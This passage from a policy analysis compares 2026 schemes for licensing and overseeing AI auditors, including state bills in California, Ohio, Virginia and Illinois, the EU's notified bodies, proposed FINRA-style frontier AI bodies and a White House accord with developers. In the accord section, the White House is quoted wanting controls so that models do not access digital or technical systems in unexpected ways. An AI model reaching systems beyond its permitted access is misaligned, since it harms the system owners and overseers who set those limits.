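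The registry may produce some of the information that SB 813 does not. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes the July 2025 version of the bill. That version would have required auditors to enroll before conducting any AI audit required by state law, and to publish their procedures in enough detail for an outsider to judge whether the procedures followed good practice. Anyone could have reported an auditor's misconduct to the state, and auditors could not have punished employees who did so. These tips would have mattered a good deal to the Government Operations Agency because it has no inspectors.

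The 2025 version also had stricter conflict-of-interest rules than SB 813. Auditors could not have held a financial interest in a client beyond their fee, taken a job with a client within 12 months of auditing it, or audited a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. But the committee's analysis describes no procedure for removing an auditor from the registry.

These rules would have applied only to audits required by state law, and California required no such audits of private AI developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found in July 2026 that lawmakers had repeatedly proposed compulsory AI audits without enacting any. For example, an early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the final law omitted this requirement. Business groups had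 argued that nobody had settled who was qualified to audit AI or which standards auditors should follow, and the committee concluded that this was the main obstacle. With a registry and a designation scheme in place, that argument will be harder to make against future bills proposing compulsory audits.

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have an independent audit every year. Auditors get access to all the materials they reasonably need, and their reports must list conflicts of interest and any material departure from the law. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the full reports, and developers must publish summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

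The Assembly committee's account of the Illinois law mentions no license for auditors, only a duty to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Illinois can therefore punish a developer that skips its audit but may have trouble stopping a developer from choosing a weak auditor. California will be able to reject weak verifiers but can't require anyone to hire a good one. A developer could hire a California-designated verifier for its Illinois audit, which would combine Illinois's audit requirement with California's screening of verifiers. SB 813 makes this easier because it directs the agency to accept, where practicable, audits prepared for similar requirements elsewhere.

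### Ohio's stronger license and stronger shield

HB 628 is much closer to the original regulatory-markets idea, and Gillian Hadfield testified for it, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*. Representative Ty Mathews introduced the bill in December 2025. It had two hearings in March 2026 but had not left its House committee by May.

Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, a verifier applies to the attorney general for a license by submitting a plan. For each risk the verifier wants to cover, the plan must define an acceptable level of safety and propose measurable outcomes, with baselines, targets and data sources. The plan must also explain how the verifier will monitor models after certifying them and when it will withdraw a certificate. The attorney general can grant a license only if every element of the plan is adequate and the verifier has shown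 that it is independent of the AI industry.

Each license names the risks it covers. A verifier with a good plan for cyberattacks and a poor one for biological weapons would get a license for cyberattacks only. This suits AI because few organizations are expert in every risk, and it prevents a verifier with a good reputation in one field from selling certificates in another.

The attorney general has less control over later changes. Under HB 628, a verifier can change its tests as soon as it notifies the attorney general, who then has six months to reject the change. After a rejection, the verifier has 30 days to correct its plan. The same rules apply whether the change makes a test stricter or weaker, so a weakened test could remain in use for about seven months, long enough for a developer to release several models. The verifier also decides whether models it has already assessed need to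 be reassessed.

HB 628 is also vague about inspection. It lets the attorney general spend license fees on "auditing" verifiers, which clearly implies that audits will happen, but it does not say what records an auditor may demand. The yearly report would give the state much more information than California's: every model the verifier had certified, aggregated results, the fixes the verifier had ordered, and whether developers had made them. Verifiers would have to keep the supporting documents for ten years.

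The attorney general could hand much of this work, including licensing, to an advisory council. Its members could not work for AI companies or own shares in them, except through funds, and could not join a developer or verifier for a year after leaving the council. The bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to the attorney general, who must require each verifier to audit the makeup of its own board.

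#### Five ways to lose an Ohio license

Ohio's attorney general would have to revoke a license after finding any of the following:

- The verifier's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The verifier departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- A model it certified causes material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent.

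The original California bill had nearly the same list but let the attorney general choose whether to act. A duty to revoke counters the usual reluctance to use a heavy penalty, but the last ground could close good verifiers. Suppose each certified model has a 2 percent chance of causing such harm each year, even after careful testing. A verifier with three models would have a 6 percent chance of facing revocation that year, and one with 20 models would have a 33 percent chance. Verifiers with the most clients would be most at risk, whatever the quality of their work.

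Under HB 628, the attorney general can give a verifier a chance to correct the problem before revoking its license, if the public interest requires it. A verifier cannot undo an injury, but it might be able to show that it had fixed the test that missed the danger. The attorney general would probably use this option often, because revoking a large verifier's license would disrupt many developers. The bill contains no smaller penalty, such as a fine or a short suspension, although the attorney general's rules could specify other corrective action.

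#### What an Ohio certificate would be worth

Ohio, like California, would not require any developer to seek verification (Maisva, 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*). The incentive to seek it is that if a certified model injured someone through a risk the certificate covered, the court would start by presuming that the defendant was not liable.

To overcome this presumption, the injured person would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than is usual in civil cases. The evidence would have to show that the defendant caused the injury through one of a list of serious failings, such as acting recklessly, misleading the verifier or ignoring a fix it had ordered. Ordinary negligence is not on the list, so a developer that was careless but told its verifier everything and did what it asked would normally be protected. The presumption California considered in 2025 was much weaker,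 since any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it would have been enough to overcome it.

The shield applies if a licensed verifier had certified the model at the time of the injury, so if a verifier lost its license, its clients would apparently be exposed to lawsuits over later injuries. That would give developers a good reason to avoid lax verifiers. But a person injured before the license was revoked would still face the presumption, even if the attorney general revoked it because of that injury.

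HB 628 includes stronger powers over verifiers than California's SB 813, but it does not clearly let the attorney general demand the test records that would show whether a certificate justified the protection it gave. Protection this large needs reliable supervision. Mistakes under SB 813 would do the public less harm.

### Virginia orders a study

In January 2026, a Virginia Senate committee backed a version of SB 384 under which the Virginia Information Technologies Agency would have licensed verifiers. A week later, the Senate's finance committee replaced it with a study (Virginia General Assembly, *Senate Bill No. 384*, 2026), possibly because of cost. The two chambers passed the study bill 84 to 14 and 40 to 0 (Fathom, 2026), and Governor Abigail Spanberger signed it in April.

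The acts give nobody power over verifiers. They require the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to consider how large the risks from AI are, whether anyone can measure them, what other states do and what a scheme would cost. If the commission favors a scheme, it must also consider whether licensing is feasible and whether the information technology agency or another agency could run it. The legislature budgeted $25,000 for the work. The report was due on November 1, 2026, and does not appear to be public yet.

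The measurement question matters most for schemes that license verifiers by results. The choice of agency has also become more awkward. Mirshahi (2026), in *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*, reports that a state watchdog concluded in October that the information technology agency was "falling short" in overseeing AI. The watchdog found unclear rules and no guidance on assessing AI risks. Such an agency would struggle to judge whether private verifiers were assessing those risks well.

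### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Republican and a Democrat, released their draft in June 2026. It would combine compulsory audits like those in Illinois with licensed verifiers like those in California. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed verifier twice a year, and CAISI would decide who got a license.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, CAISI would set verifiers' qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice. Verifiers would check whether a developer was complying with the act and whether its safety framework was adequate. The second check is valuable because a developer can fully follow a weak framework. Developers would have to give verifiers prompt access to staff, records and unredacted materials.

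CAISI would receive and review the results, and it could suspend or revoke a verifier's license or impose other discipline. If an audit suggested that a developer had broken the law, CAISI would refer the case to the attorney general or another federal agency. It would publish periodic summaries of the findings. The committee's account does not mention a right to repeat a verifier's tests, and without that right CAISI might have to accept the verifier's findings.

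Even with that right, CAISI would have trouble rechecking every audit. Twelve developers audited twice a year would produce 24 audits. If each recheck cost $3 million, repeating them all would cost $72 million a year, almost five times CAISI's operating budget and most of the larger budget Obernolte wants for it.

The draft also leaves developers to hire their verifiers. Anthropic proposed a similar requirement for independent evaluators the same month, but suggested government or pooled funding so that no evaluator would depend on a particular developer. Under its proposal, evaluators would publish their own reviews and say whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. CAISI's summaries would contain only aggregate findings, so outsiders could not use them to identify a lax verifier or a careless developer.

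### Notified bodies in the European Union

The EU AI Act relies on private assessors, called notified bodies, for a limited group of products. Some biometric systems, such as those that identify people remotely, need a certificate from a notified body if the provider has not fully applied recognized technical standards. AI built into products such as medical devices may need one under the rules for those products. Most other high-risk systems, including hiring software, need only the provider's own assessment. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models such as GPT-5 without notified bodies.

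Each EU member state has an authority that designates and monitors notified bodies. An applicant has to show that it is competent, insured and independent of the companies it assesses and of their competitors. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which can object within two weeks if the applicant has formal accreditation, or within two months if it relies on other evidence. The body cannot start work if any of them objects. This prevents a careless national authority from admitting a weak assessor to the whole European market unchecked, which could happen with medical devices before the breast implant scandal.

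Notified bodies must give the authority all relevant documents on request, including those of the companies they assess. SB 813 and HB 628 contain no express power to read such files. If the authority has good reason to think that a body no longer meets the requirements, it must investigate without delay and let the body respond. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is.

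The Commission can also investigate a notified body. If it finds that the body no longer qualifies, it asks the member state to act. If the member state does nothing, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation itself. None of the American texts has an equivalent. If California's agency failed to oversee its verifiers, no other public body could remove their designations under SB 813.

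The act also specifies what happens to certificates when the authority restricts, suspends or withdraws a body's designation. The authority must report on the effect on certificates within three months and order the body to cancel any it should not have issued. During a suspension, other certificates can stay valid if the authority confirms within a month that they pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and sets a timetable for fixing the problem. After a withdrawal, they can stay valid for nine months on much the same terms as certificates for medical devices. Even if the designation is unchanged, certificates expire after at most four years for stand-alone high-risk systems and five for AI in regulated products.

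The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2, 2025, but the duties that would create most of their work take effect later. The act originally set August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Authorities can therefore assess applicants before companies need certificates. Illinois, by contrast, has made audits compulsory before any state has designated a verifier.

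## Powers over a single supervised body for frontier AI

Four plans for a single AI standards body or regulator circulated in the United States in 2026, and none has become law. Only the Standards Authority for Frontier AI still seemed to be advancing by autumn, and it would have no parent agency. Under the other three plans, the body would have a parent agency, but the public knows little about what that agency could do.

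| | Hassabis's standards body | Google's FARO | Bessent plan | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Personal proposal from July | Company proposal from June | Apparently stalled | Companies hope to launch by early 2027 |
| Parent agency | Federal, not named | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another | SEC | None |
| Rule approval | Not specified | "Ultimate veto" | Not reported | None |
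| Inspection of the body | Not specified | Not specified | Not reported | None |
| Board appointment | Seats for independent experts and open-source representatives; no word on who appoints | Independent and industry directors; no word on who appoints | Not reported | Companies are discussing candidates for top posts |
| Funding control | Mostly industry money; no word on who approves the budget | Industry money; no word on who approves the budget | Unclear | None |
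| License withdrawal | Not specified | Not specified | Not reported | None |

### What the four plans leave open

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that developers at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months. If the SEC's timetable applied, a contested change could take 240 days, and the body would have updated the tests twice more by then. Hassabis does not say whether the parent agency would have to approve the tests.

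The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers "if deemed necessary," but Hassabis does not say who would make that judgment. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) presents this and model screening as the body's two main powers. The slowdown power would be the easiest to abuse, since a slowdown protects whichever company is ahead. When AI companies later asked for an antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

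Google calls its version a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) names FINRA, NERC and the PCAOB among the models for FARO and notes that a government agency has the "ultimate veto" over such bodies. But the SEC appoints all of the PCAOB's board members and none of FINRA's, so these examples don't settle who would choose FARO's directors.

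Under Google's more detailed audit proposal, developers would hire established audit firms to check each year whether the developers had followed their own safety frameworks. The auditors would see a predefined set of documents, such as model cards, which describe a model's abilities and tests. Developers could respond to the findings before the auditors finished their report, which would go to FARO confidentially.

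These terms protect trade secrets and encourage quick repairs, but they would make the audits hard to check. An auditor with a fixed list of documents could not ask for an unlisted one, such as the internal survey that METR criticized. A parent agency that saw only the final report would not know what the auditor first found, and Google does not say that the agency would see even the final report.

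Outsiders know the Bessent plan only from press reports. According to Bloomberg's account in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Wall Street firms and AI companies would both have a larger part in setting safety standards. Banks fear cyberattacks, so they would have reason to resist lax cybersecurity rules, but less reason to press for expensive tests for biological weapons risks. It was unclear who would pay for the body or what the SEC would do. In July the plan was with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and President Trump had not yet reviewed it.

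### The companies go ahead alone

OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to proceed without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, called the Standards Authority, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and do not appear to have done so by early December.

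The fullest account of how this happened is 李's Chinese summary of that reporting, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House's draft executive order for a public-private regulator stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia spoke out against new AI rules. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

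The Standards Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI. Stan notes that they had not set out its enforcement powers either. Meta and many developers of open models would probably stay outside the first round of assessments, and the Authority could not make them join because it would be a voluntary body.

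Without a parent agency, the founders also judge whether their own appointees are independent. According to 李, the possible scientific advisers included Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. The planners had not yet approached everyone on their list. Christiano's expertise might well outweigh the conflict of interest, but a public agency would normally set the rule for deciding that. OpenAI's own *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* had said in June that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments."

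### Mark Thomas's design

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes the most specific plan. Congress would create a body that every company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations would have to join. Only a few models had passed that threshold by July.

Thomas would have the parent agency set the threshold and later replace it with one based on what models can do. Hassabis would leave this to the body, and Google would leave it to either the body or a federal standards agency. Thomas's proposal is better, because if the body set the threshold, its existing members could use it to burden a new rival or to keep it from voting.

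The body's rules would take effect only with the parent agency's approval. The agency could also ask for a rule on a particular subject by a legal deadline, as FERC can, and write the rule itself if the body's response was inadequate, as the SEC can. Thomas expects the body to draft promptly because its members would rather write the rules than have the government do it.

To stop a politicized agency from taking over the drafting, Thomas would limit the subjects it could address, require public comment on its requests, make it give reasons and let courts settle disputes. These safeguards take time. If the agency allowed 30 days for comments, gave the body 90 days to respond and then needed 90 more to write its own rule, the process would take seven months, not counting any lawsuit. Thomas does not mention an emergency procedure or say whether a new test counts as a rule that needs approval.

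**Board.** Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Member companies would elect the industry governors, so that no company had a seat by right. A new independent governor would need the support of most industry governors and most sitting independent ones. The parent could veto the choice, but only the board could remove a member. Terms would be staggered and longer than four years, so that no president could replace the whole board in one term.

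Double approval should produce governors whom both sides respect, but it also lets the industry block appointments. Suppose the body copied FINRA's current board of 12 public and 10 industry governors, with five-year terms. Two or three public seats would open each year, and five of the ten industry governors could deny every candidate a majority. If the seats stayed empty, the public majority could disappear in about a year. Thomas doesn't say what should happen in a deadlock. The parent could fill any seat that stayed vacant for more than, say, 60 days, which would give the industry governors a reason to compromise.

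A levy on companies that supply computing power would fund the body. These companies would pass the cost on to their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withhold its contribution. The law would set a minimum and maximum levy as a share of spending on computing, and the parent would approve the budget.

The minimum rate matters because good staff are expensive. Thomas suggests about $1 million a year for an AI engineer. If the levy applied to $200 billion of spending and the minimum rate were 0.05 percent, the body would receive $100 million, which would pay for 100 such engineers but leave nothing for other expenses. A minimum rate improves on the SEC's control of the PCAOB's budget, which has a ceiling but no minimum. But a hostile parent could still collect the levy and refuse to let the body spend it, so the law should set a minimum budget too. The levy should also cover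 computers that developers such as Google own and use themselves, or those developers would pay less than rivals that rent.

**Enforcement.** The body's examiners would check how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. They would also check models used only internally. A developer could appeal a finding to the board, then to the parent and finally to a federal court. The parent could also prosecute developers directly. Thomas expects the parent to focus on major cases, such as suspending a model already in use, and to leave routine examinations and lighter penalties to the body.

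Thomas argues that the body would have reason to enforce its rules because some member will always want a rival investigated. This is plausible for a rule that burdens one developer more than another, but it fails when all of them benefit from leniency, as the Nasdaq dealers did when they avoided quoting prices in odd eighths. The better safeguard in Thomas's plan is the parent's own staff of testers, who could recheck models the body had passed, though Thomas doesn't say they must.

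Each developer would also name safety officers from its own staff, who would form a committee across companies and could warn the board about new risks. The body could license these officers, and those who signed off on tests would be personally accountable. A license that an employer can't take away might make it easier for officers to refuse to sign, although they would still depend on the developers for their salaries.

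### If the body itself fails

Thomas would let the parent "examine and sanction" the body but does not say what the sanctions would be. The plan does not include powers to suspend the body, end its legal status or hand its work to a successor. This is the largest gap, since a compulsory body would have no competitor to take over its work.

Suppose the parent's testers found that the body had passed several dangerous models because most of its governors wanted to keep testing cheap. The parent could fine the body, but the money would come from the levy, which everyone who buys computing power pays. It could reject the budget, but that would leave an already weak regulator with fewer examiners. It could veto new governors, but with 22 seats and five-year terms, it would take almost three years for a majority of seats to come up for replacement. Even then, the parent could only reject candidates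 and wait for the same governors to propose others.

The SEC has more power than this over FINRA, since it can remove a governor for failing to enforce the rules. Thomas would not let the parent remove board members because, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, any parent answers to the president, and an independent board is the main remaining protection against political swings. That is a good reason to rule out dismissal at will, which gave the PCAOB two new boards in five years, but a weaker reason to rule out dismissal for proven neglect, after a hearing and with a right to go to court.

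The parent could still write the missing rules and prosecute the developers itself. In the short run, this may be more useful than a power to close the body, because it doesn't require a successor body. But Thomas plans for a parent that handles a few serious cases, and a parent of that size could not suddenly examine every developer. It would also be limited to government salaries and would have lost the cooperation of the people who knew the models best.

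Congress could fill much of the gap by giving the parent powers like the SEC's under section 19(h) to restrict the body's activities or suspend it. The parent could then take over only the failing program, such as biological testing. To run the program, it would need the right to use the body's staff and computers, since it could not replace them within weeks.

### The SEC, CAISI or a new agency

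Thomas compares most of the possible parents and prefers an agency built from CAISI. This agency would take over CAISI's testing of unreleased models and its coordination with other agencies. It would stay in the Commerce Department but leave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator.

| | SEC | Agency built from CAISI | New independent agency |
|---|---|---|---|
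| Main advantage | Long experience of supervising private regulators | People who already test frontier models | Freedom from an existing agency's habits |
| Main weakness | Lacks the expertise and security clearances to test for cyber and biological threats | No regulatory experience; sits in a department that promotes industry | Could take years to set up |
| What Congress would have to do | Extend the SEC's authority to AI | Give CAISI's testers regulatory powers and much more money | Create and staff an agency from nothing |

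Congress gave FERC and the FTC roles over NERC and HISA similar to the SEC's role over FINRA. Fortune (2026) therefore overstates the legal case for choosing the SEC when it calls the SEC the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them. The SEC's authority over FINRA also concerns securities, so a compulsory regulator for AI developers would need a new law whichever agency oversaw it.

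The SEC's experience is still valuable, particularly in reviewing rules and inspecting a private body's files, but an agency can borrow that experience more easily than it can borrow AI testers. A few people from the SEC team that inspects FINRA could help a new agency write its procedures. If the SEC were the parent agency, it would have to rely on another agency's testers whenever it doubted a result, and that agency might have other priorities.

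Thomas argues that formal independence no longer favors any agency, since the president can now dismiss the leaders of all of them. This is right about control, but agencies still differ in openness. The SEC's commissioners vote, and two of them published their objections when it removed the PCAOB's chair in 2021. A single official at Commerce can yield to the White House without leaving a public record like that. An agency built from CAISI would be safer if it were led by a small commission, or at least had to publish its reasons when it overrules the supervised body.

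Commerce's export-control powers could also distort its role as parent. In June it used them to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model. A developer appealing one of the private body's decisions to Commerce would know that the department could also use these powers to shut down its model. Google's other two suggestions, Treasury and Energy, would avoid this conflict, but Thomas thinks Treasury is too far removed from the technology and Energy has too little regulatory experience.

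### Critics and conditional supporters

Steele (2026) argues that self-regulation could be one part of AI policy but never the whole, and warns against a system that entrenches a few incumbents. The paper, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, was written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank.

Thomas's best answers are that the parent would set the threshold for membership and that taking part costs very little compared with training a frontier model. The second answer works for large developers but not for a small company that wants to offer someone else's open model. That company would have to show that the model met rules it had no vote on. Thomas would reduce this burden with a public register of open models that the government had already tested at its own expense.

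In the Brookings Institution's *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) fault political and industry leaders for swinging between industry-led self-regulation and strict approval before release. They want Congress to pass rules that are international in scope and give a voice to civil society and the people AI affects. Thomas agrees that a law is essential but disagrees with them about whether it should create a private body or an ordinary regulator.

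Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator industry funding, higher pay and faster procedures, but overstates the case in saying that it has never done so. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency is funded by fees from the national banks it supervises and pays its staff outside the normal federal scale. Thomas is more convincing about salaries of $1 million, which no federal regulator pays its engineers. The strength of the argument for a private body therefore depends partly on whether good testers would accept much less.

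Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, also from Brookings, stresses that AI companies need to make decisions in the public interest. An earlier Brookings article, *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, called for enforceable standards for everyone, because companies would otherwise cut corners to compete. This reasoning is a strong objection to the Standards Authority, which companies could ignore or leave, but a much weaker one to a compulsory body with a government parent, which is one way to make standards uniform and enforceable.

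*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* defends supervised self-regulation against the fear of capture. It points out that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and argues that a supervised body would replace this with a public process in which outsiders can take part. Rulemaking would be public, since the parent would publish rules for comment, but influence over how strictly examiners test a model would remain hard to see. Lobbying would also continue, because companies could lobby both the body and its parent.

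Public comment also comes too late to change the body's purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. FARO would deal with national security and public safety, while Google would leave matters such as children's safety and jobs to other laws. A narrow task does make a private regulator easier to supervise, so the better remedy is for Congress itself to define the task.

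Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, think a body modeled on FINRA could work under certain conditions. They would separate three jobs that most of the other plans combine. Money from outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" means. Developers would pay for shared testing equipment and software. Research institutes and civil rights groups would evaluate the models, with guaranteed access to all of them, including those a company uses only internally.

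Industry funding has been likened to credit rating agencies' fees. A compulsory levy would be much safer than such fees, but writing standards costs far less than testing models, so paying for the standards with public money would be a cheap extra protection. Separating the three jobs also has a drawback, since the parent would have to inspect several organizations, and each could blame the others for a failure.

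The three authors also warn that nobody yet knows how to measure a frontier model's safety reliably. They would have the body certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one version of a model on one day, which suits models that change often. But good processes don't guarantee good results, as the Solicitors Regulation Authority's improvement plan showed, so the body would also need to test the models.

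Secrecy could weaken every oversight power. Test results on cyberattacks or biological weapons may be classified, and a body that holds every developer's unreleased models would attract foreign spies. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest publishing ratings, giving developers confidential findings and classifying the details of dangerous abilities. Congress should set these levels of disclosure in advance, because an agency could otherwise classify a recheck to hide embarrassing results.

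### The White House accord

For now, the federal government has an agreement with developers instead of a regulator. On September 29, six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

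The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, a former head of the SEC, chairs the task force.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
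| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance |

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." That is sensible to audit, but, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet the December date just by signing a contract.

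The government holds none of the five oversight powers under these terms. The companies write the standards, choose and pay the auditors, and pick the directors who review compliance. The published commitments do not mention a government right to inspect an auditor's work, and auditors hold no license that could be revoked. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding."

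The administration can still pressure the companies, as it did with Anthropic in June. That might make a company hire an auditor on time, but it would do little to make the auditor thorough, because officials would not see the tests. The Standards Authority could eventually screen the auditors, since its founders want it to certify them. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the accord, so the auditors they hire would then need certificates from a body that those same companies set up.
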